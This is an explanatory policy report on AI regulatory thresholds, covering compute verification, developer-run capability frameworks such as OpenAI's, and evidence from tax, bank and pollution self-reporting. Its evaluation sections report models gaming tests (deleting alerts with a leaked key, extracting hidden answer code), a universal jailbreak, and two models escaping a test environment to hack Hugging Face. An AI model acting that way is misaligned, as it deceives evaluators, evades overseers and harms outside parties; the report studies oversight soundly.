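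The larger estimates rely heavily on extrapolation. The biggest published run of this kind used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulation extrapolates from these to up to 250 times as many. The simulation also assumes plenty of fresh training data and computers that finish on time. However, Rahman generally assumes that efficiency gets worse beyond the tested range, and new methods could improve it.

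Rahman expects internet monitoring and limits on connection speed to have little effect, and recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and registering sites by memory as well as processing speed. These measures would matter most if a future system required hardware to be registered. The current thresholds apply to models, so a company that wants to understate its compute can use one well-known data centre and report a lower number, without needing hundreds of hidden sites.

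### How an outsider could check the figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rated how close each was to practical use. It found that existing government schemes rely on self-reported compute figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is correct or that a company has disclosed every relevant training run.

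Cloud billing records are the easiest place to start, and Ansari rates them as usable now. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an auditor $N$, $L$ and $H$ in the hardware formula. The customer can't alter the cloud company's copy. For the run with 4,096 chips, the bill would show about 6.8 million chip-hours, which proves that the total was no higher than $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the amount the chips would perform at full theoretical speed. The bill can't show whether utilisation was 40% or 42%, or which hours were used for training.

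Cloud bills would be more useful for catching a large lie than a small one. If a company reported $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP but had rented 40 million H100-hours, it would have to explain what it did with the rest of that time. However, one cloud company's records don't include chips rented elsewhere, and a developer with its own data centre has no cloud bill.

Electricity use is already metered, and a training run draws a lot of power for weeks, so meter readings can reveal a large site that a company has not declared. But climate models and other scientific computing also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm. A meter reading is therefore weak evidence of whether a company that reports $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP actually used $1.03 \times 10^{25}$.

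A workload classifier is a program that uses signals such as power, memory use and network traffic to detect whether a job is AI training. Ansari cites earlier research in which classifiers were 95% accurate across ten types of model, but nobody in that research tried to disguise the work. Researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion, and accuracy falls when a developer divides its training between cloud companies.

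A classifier that detects AI training with 95% accuracy could still produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 of the others, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. The classifier could help an auditor choose which jobs to examine, but it would not measure their compute, so it would add little when a company admits to a training run and disputes only its size.

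Outside researchers can estimate compute from published parameter counts, training data and hardware, but they have less to work with when developers keep these details secret. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and another 126 that might have been, so nearly two-fifths of the possible cases were uncertain. Such estimates can help regulators decide which companies to question, but they are a weak basis for a fine.

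On-chip metering would count operations, the quantity the law uses, instead of inferring them from time or electricity. H100 chips already have performance counters, but these were designed for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari judges that secure metering still requires research and development, with no working prototype in the literature. The estimates in Ansari's review are 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use, or about five and a half to eight years in all. A meter would also need a way to distinguish the operations that count, since tests and failed experiments run on the same chips.

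Physical inspection is possible today but takes a lot of work. For now, an investigator would probably learn the most by combining it with billing records, logs of individual jobs and interviews with engineers. The Commission can demand documents from the model provider, and a cloud company's copy of the bills would help show whether those documents were complete.

### When a rough figure is enough

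A regulator may not need a precise figure if the models it cares about are far above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates, cited by Rahman, that GPT-4 took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$. To report GPT-5 as below the EU threshold, OpenAI would have to leave out about 85% of that estimate. No plausible choice of utilisation rate could explain a gap that large, and outsiders could detect it even with a crude estimate. The company's choice of counting method therefore doesn't affect the outcome, as with ChatGPT's user count.

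There is a good case for the EU threshold as a way to catch false reports about the largest models. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and chose it partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The 30% margin affects only models just above the threshold, whose providers are also among the most likely to have a reasonable case that their models are not the most advanced.

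The argument is weaker against distillation. If a company could use it to train a model comparable to GPT-5 with a tenth of the compute, it would need $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and could report that figure truthfully. The Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities, but would first have to discover and measure them.

The argument also depends on where the threshold is. GPT-5's estimated compute is more than six times the EU threshold but about a third below the American one of $10^{26}$ FLOP. If the estimate is off by a factor of 1.5, that could decide whether California's rules cover the model. Later models may be well above $10^{26}$, but a developer near that figure has the same opportunities to influence the result as a smaller developer near the EU threshold.

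A higher EU threshold would create this problem for more of the leading developers. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass $10^{25}$ FLOP in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to $10^{26}$. That would spare many less advanced models from the extra duties, but the Commission would need more accurate compute figures from companies with models near the new threshold.

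## Capability thresholds judged by the developer

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the leading AI developers also test their models for dangerous abilities. They set out what to test for and how to respond to the results in company policies called frontier safety frameworks. In the notation from the first section, a developer with its own framework supplies the category $c$ and also writes much of the function $O$.

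Twelve companies had published such frameworks when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them. Some laws now rely on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and implement a framework, and the state's attorney general enforces the law (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework.

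### From a test score to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model at the High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be strong enough.

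For cyberattacks, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

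Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for more research. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews a second report, which covers the safeguards, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

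The group bases its decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on scores alone. OpenAI can therefore disregard a test that turns out to be flawed, and an outsider who knows every score still can't work out which level OpenAI should declare. OpenAI may invite outside evaluators when it thinks a deployment warrants them, but nobody outside the company has to agree with the result.

### Choices that can change the level

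A developer can interpret terms such as "reasonably hardened" in its own favour, as it can with "preparatory" in the EU's AI Act. It also makes many technical choices that a reader of the final declaration may never notice.

One is how hard to try. OpenAI commits to testing with its strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model, describes a set of 15 simulated network attacks called Cyber Range. The model gets 16 attempts at each attack and passes if one attempt succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of passing is

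$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81.$$

With four attempts, that chance would fall to 34%. OpenAI's rule is therefore good at finding abilities that appear only occasionally, but a developer that wanted a lower level could allow fewer attempts.

The choice of tests matters too. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 simulated attacks (80%). Four of these were new, and it passed 10 of the 11 older ones (91%). If the indicative threshold had been 85% (an invented figure), adding the new attacks would have moved the model from above it to below it. OpenAI had a good reason to add them, since a test that models almost always pass can't distinguish between strong models.

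Scoring raises a similar problem. In one simulated attack, the model had to avoid setting off too many alarms. It set them off, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used the key to delete the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the mistake and recorded a fail because the model could not complete the revised task. Counting the original success would have raised the pass rate to 87%. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes a higher level more likely.

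A developer also chooses which version of a model to test, and when. Under OpenAI's framework, a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High level ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. Even a thorough test can become outdated when users find better ways to get results from the same model, so OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model may also underperform in a test, so even a developer acting in good faith can assign it too low a level.

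Finally, the developer can rewrite the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The April 2025 version removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. It permits the release of models rated High with safeguards. It also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

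### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much a single scoring rule can matter (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

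| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

To see why the rule has such a large effect, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rule puts the model below the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon. In METR's test, discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

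METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and its task suite is unreliable at the upper end of this range. METR did not develop the model and published all three results, so the spread is not evidence that anyone manipulated the test. But if a framework set a threshold at 40 hours, a developer that could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could also choose whether its model crossed the threshold.

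There are arguments for more than one rule. A model that copies the answer to a programming task has not shown that it can write the program. In a cybersecurity test, however, finding an unintended way in may be the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex's use of the exposed key as realistic.

METR, an outside evaluator, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which roughly requires a model to be able to fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

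Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A High level declared as a precaution

Developers do not always choose the level with the lightest duties. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to carry that level, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

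OpenAI tested its models on expert hacking puzzles, consistent exploitation of known kinds of web flaws, and simulated network attacks. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of these tests. GPT-5.3-Codex met the indicative thresholds on all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High level. But the system card calls success on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for that level, so OpenAI could have argued for the lower level without contradicting its own tests.

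Outsiders examined some of this. The security company Irregular tested a near-final version of the model, which succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the problems in a separate test of long, multi-stage operations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model's cyber abilities. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards and, after about ten hours, found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around them on many topics. Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage.

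OpenAI also found that the model was below High for AI self-improvement, based on two tests built from its own code and past research problems. The system card describes no outside test of this finding. It may be right, since the model did no better than its predecessor on either test, but outsiders cannot repeat a test that uses a company's private code.

The precautionary High classification is evidence that OpenAI was not simply gaming the thresholds, because it brought extra monitoring and identity checks for some users. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the higher level burdened OpenAI. Logged-in users kept access to the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, and OpenAI released the model on the day it published the safety report. A developer has less reason to avoid declaring a level if it can keep that level's requirements manageable.

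### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The group accepted the High level but said OpenAI had left out some of the required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research.

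The argument depends on two neighbouring columns in a table in OpenAI's framework. One column describes the risk that a model with High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could escape the systems that restrain it. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The next column requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but does not mention autonomy.

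OpenAI reads the duty as applying only to models with both abilities. In the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

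Another part of the framework supports the critics. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a developer can make when reporting on its safeguards against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that claim in such a report, for the Safety Advisory Group to review, instead of treating it as a reason not to write one. Still, OpenAI's account of what it meant is plausible, because a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer opportunities to do this kind of harm.

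OpenAI interpreted the condition and also judged whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the long-range autonomy that its reading required. It told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but it admits in the system card that it had no robust test for it. The outside evidence is mixed. CAISI saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis, but the model completely failed Irregular's test of multi-stage operations.

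No authority appears to have ruled on the complaint. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework.

In May 2026, OpenAI changed the document it designates as its framework under SB 53 to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document labels almost the same cyber abilities "Tier 2" and "Tier 3". It omits the disputed duty and the pledge to halt development at the top level, and commits OpenAI to "appropriate" measures that keep risk acceptable.

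A complaint like the Midas Project's would now have less specific wording to rely on. However, OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and a court might read them that way. The new framework does commit OpenAI to publishing material changes, and the reasons for them, within 30 days.

### Did OpenAI's models reach Critical?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High for cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several safety experts argued the attack had met the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

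Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were at Critical on a plain reading of the framework. But he saw how OpenAI could dispute this. The framework refers to zero-days "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have included the most serious kind, such as those that give control over the core of an operating system.

That objection applies to only one of the two ways to reach Critical. The other requires a novel attack on a hardened target, and the framework's examples of novel operations include ones using new zero-days. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The critics therefore have a good case based on the framework's wording. OpenAI could still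 answer that Hugging Face was not "hardened", a term the framework leaves to OpenAI's interpretation. When Nolan asked whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report.

The attack also weakens OpenAI's February argument as a defence for later models. These models reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI would find it harder to claim that they lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were this time.

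In August, OpenAI again declared a concern before it had firm proof. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This is further evidence against simple gaming, because a Critical level would bring duties during development as well as before release.

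On the day of the August announcement, however, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so the rewrite is not suspicious in itself. But a company that revises its duties at this point already knows which model they may affect and how burdensome each duty would be.

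Official action in California has focused on the attack. The attorney general announced a formal investigation in September and later served a subpoena for more information about cyber incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

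The Associated Press does not mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex in its account of the lawsuit, so the case may leave the February complaint unresolved. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state considers risky. Unlike SB 53's capped fines, that penalty would grow with those profits.

### What outside reviews cover

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve frameworks could have scored 54%.

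The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for AI companies, which have had far less time than airlines to develop their methods. But several gaps affect how much control a developer has over its declared level. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

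The assessment covers companies' written frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues caution that practice may differ. A company might test its models carefully despite a vague framework, or ignore a precise one, so a high score does not mean that the company assigned the right level to a particular model.

To judge a particular level, a reader needs to know how the evaluators reached it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) checked whether evaluation reports provided this kind of context. It scored 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators, published between October 2023 and February 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

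| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What assumptions they made | 0.56 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How the developer or sponsor chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about evaluators' access and resources, which makes a reassuring result hard to interpret. If an evaluator had only the public version of a model, a low score might mean either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that it refused to use it. Seventeen reports gave no information about how evaluators were chosen or paid, so readers could not tell whether the evaluator had a financial reason to please the developer.

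Staufer and colleagues scored how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. Their sample also predates the 2026 evaluations, some of which disclose more. METR listed the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol it received, including one without the usual safety restrictions, and described OpenAI's right to review METR's post. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card gives the number of turns Irregular allowed per challenge and the settings it used, but not how OpenAI chose Irregular or what OpenAI paid.

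## What other regulated fields show about self-reported inputs

Staufer and colleagues showed that few evaluation reports disclose how a developer chose and paid its evaluators, but they did not show whether the payment changed the findings. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign similar companies different ways of choosing and paying evaluators, then compare the resulting reports with the truth. Nobody appears to have done this for AI audits. The evidence on AI consists mostly of simulations, interviews and counts of published documents, so measured effects have to come from tax, banking and pollution control, where regulators have relied on self-reported figures for much longer.

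### Danish tax returns

In Denmark, employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, while people declare some other income themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) compared evasion on the two kinds of income in a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

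The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income. They had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion left to deter. Someone who understates a salary contradicts the employer's figure, so they are likely to be caught even if no auditor visits.

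People were randomly assigned to receive an audit or a letter, but the kind of income they earned was not random. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, so the gap between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence than the effect of the letters. Auditors also miss some undeclared cash, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

For training compute, a cloud company's bill could provide the same kind of check as the employer's report, although some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve. No outsider keeps a similar record of a system's intended purpose or capability level.

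### German banks that estimated their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the required amount with their own models. The main input is the bank's estimate of the probability that a borrower will default within the next year. A bank gains from even a small reduction in this estimate because it then needs less capital, whereas an AI developer gains only if its compute figure falls below a threshold.

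*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared these estimates with the defaults that followed between 2008 and 2012. The data covered 1,603 German banks and loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the banks, mostly large ones, used their own models, but these banks accounted for about half the loans.

Supervisors had to approve a bank's models for each group of loans before the bank could use them to set capital. For several years, the bank's estimates therefore determined its capital for some loans but not for others. A firm might have borrowed from two banks, only one of which had its capital set by its estimate for that loan. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it determined the bank's capital. At the median estimate, that reduced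 the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The averages across all loans from the 45 banks show the same pattern.

| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate, lowest to highest | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. If they had used actual default rates to calculate capital for these loans, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more.

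The financial crisis might explain some of the underestimation, but probably not all of it. A model built on good years will miss a downturn, yet the banks did not underestimate defaults on loans still waiting for approval, and the gap between the two groups of loans persisted after the economy recovered. The underestimation was also largest where it saved the most capital, and banks that were short of capital gave lower default estimates for the same firm than banks with plenty.

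Banks underestimated defaults more on new loans. In 2009, the underestimate was about 0.8 percentage points greater for loans from the year after the reform than for loans from the year before it. Banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, since Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a loan's estimate when it moved to the new rules. They compare the bias to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. For instance, a bank might stop recording doubts about a firm's managers that no supervisor could verify. Behn and colleagues state that they are not studying outright fraud, and the behaviour is closer to a favourable reading of the rules than to a false statement.

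Supervisors had examined every one of these models, and banks had to have used them internally for at least three years. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who didn't. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate every borrower's probability of default. If one firm's true risk is 4% and another's is 2%, estimates of 2% and 1% rank them correctly but are only half the true risk. Approving a company's method therefore does not guarantee that the figures it later produces are accurate, so someone has to compare them with outcomes.

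These results come from one country in an unusual period. Behn and colleagues also had to infer interest rates from repayment records for a small part of the sample. They did not weigh the missing capital against possible benefits, such as the growth in lending by banks that adopted the models, which was about 9% relative to other banks.

### Minimum capital floors

Banking regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from its own estimates. The basic capital requirement is 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments after an adjustment for risk. Under the final version of Basel III, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed in 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The EU began phasing in this floor in 2025.

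Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If the bank's own models give €60 billion, the floor raises the figure to €72.5 billion and the capital requirement from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. If its models give €80 billion, the floor has no effect, and the bank could still reduce its capital requirement by €0.6 billion by lowering its estimate to €72.5 billion. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by underestimating risk, but it does not make the estimates accurate.

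The floor might not have affected the average loan in the German data. The average risk weight, the share of a loan that counts towards risk-weighted assets, was 49.0% under the banks' models and 61.6% under the standard method. The banks' figure is about 80% of the standard one, which is above the floor. This comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans and Basel III also changed the standard method.

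The floor also brings back a problem that Basel II was meant to solve. Under the older rules, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one, so it had a reason to lend to the risky one and earn more interest. A bank at the floor likewise gets no capital relief for choosing safer borrowers.

The equivalent in AI regulation would be a set of duties that apply whichever tier a company declares, like the "baseline plus" scheme that a commenter proposed to NTIA. If the CV program's maker had to spend €150,000 on basic tests even in the light tier, a false declaration would save it €250,000 instead of €400,000. With a €5 million penalty, the break-even detection probability would fall from 8% to 5% without the regulator having to examine any more declarations.

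### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The German banks produced their own figures, but industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat pay someone else to produce theirs. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

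The rules were meant to protect the auditors' independence. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

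Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the audits in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
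- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual system. Auditors there had no notice that this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

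| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and "dust" means fine particles in the gas from a plant's boiler. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors who invented a reading tended to choose one slightly below the limit, perhaps because a very low reading would have looked odd. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the 39% in the table is still well above the colleges' 14%.

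In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system than at the others. This suggests that the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors. The evidence is weaker when Duflo and colleagues compare each firm's readings with those of the colleges, because that sample is small and the difference within firms is not statistically significant.

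The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant received all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A better-paid auditor could still invent readings if nobody repeated them. If readings were repeated but plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

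### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audit system than at plants under the usual system, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for some of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

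The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because slightly dirty plants had little to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

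Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if the colleges started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### The plants that filed no audit

Whether a plant in Gujarat needs one of these audits depends on what it makes, how much wastewater it produces and where the water goes. Some dye makers, for example, need one only if they discharge at least 25,000 litres a day, so the volume is a classification input. The regulator had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit.

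Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, although they appeared to need one. Most claimed they were not eligible. Some had changed products or closed, and the regulator had exempted others in the past, so many of these claims may have been correct. Other plants risked a penalty, which could be closure.

The reform did not solve this problem. In the second year, 70% of the reformed plants filed an audit, compared with 64% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the usual system, especially dirty plants tended not to file. Independent auditors made the reports more truthful, but many plants still did not file. Similarly, stricter rules for New York's bias auditors would not affect an employer that considers its hiring tool exempt.

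### Defence contractors that scored their own security

US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. Since late 2020, many have had to score themselves and file the result with the Defense Department. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most requirements it fails, and the lowest possible score is −203.

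A company's self-reported score can be far higher than an outsider's. In March 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a $4.6 million settlement with the contractor MORSECORP, which it said had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but MORSECORP did not update its filing until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

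A single settlement can't show how common such scores are. Government assessors rescore some contractors, but there seems to be no published comparison of the two sets of scores for a random sample. In 2019, before the scores were compulsory, the Defense Department's inspector general audited a small group of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required protections in place. The finding supports the case for outside checks, but it doesn't show how far self-scores overstate security.

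The Defense Department has since begun to move many contractors to outside certification through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme. The programme's contract rule took effect in November 2025. Companies with less sensitive information can still assess themselves. Many of the others will need a certificate from an accredited assessor every three years, and government assessors handle the most sensitive work. The department decides which level a contract requires, so a company cannot get a lighter check by declaring a lower level.

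But a contractor still chooses and pays its own outside assessor, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system. Accreditation may restrain assessors more than the threat of losing a certificate did in Gujarat. The department could test this by having government assessors repeat a random share of the certifications and publishing the differences.

### When companies report their own violations

Self-reporting sometimes accompanies real improvement. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that volunteered such reports later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted inspections away from these facilities, and their later improvement suggests this was reasonable.

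An earlier paper by Short and Toffel, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined when US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record.

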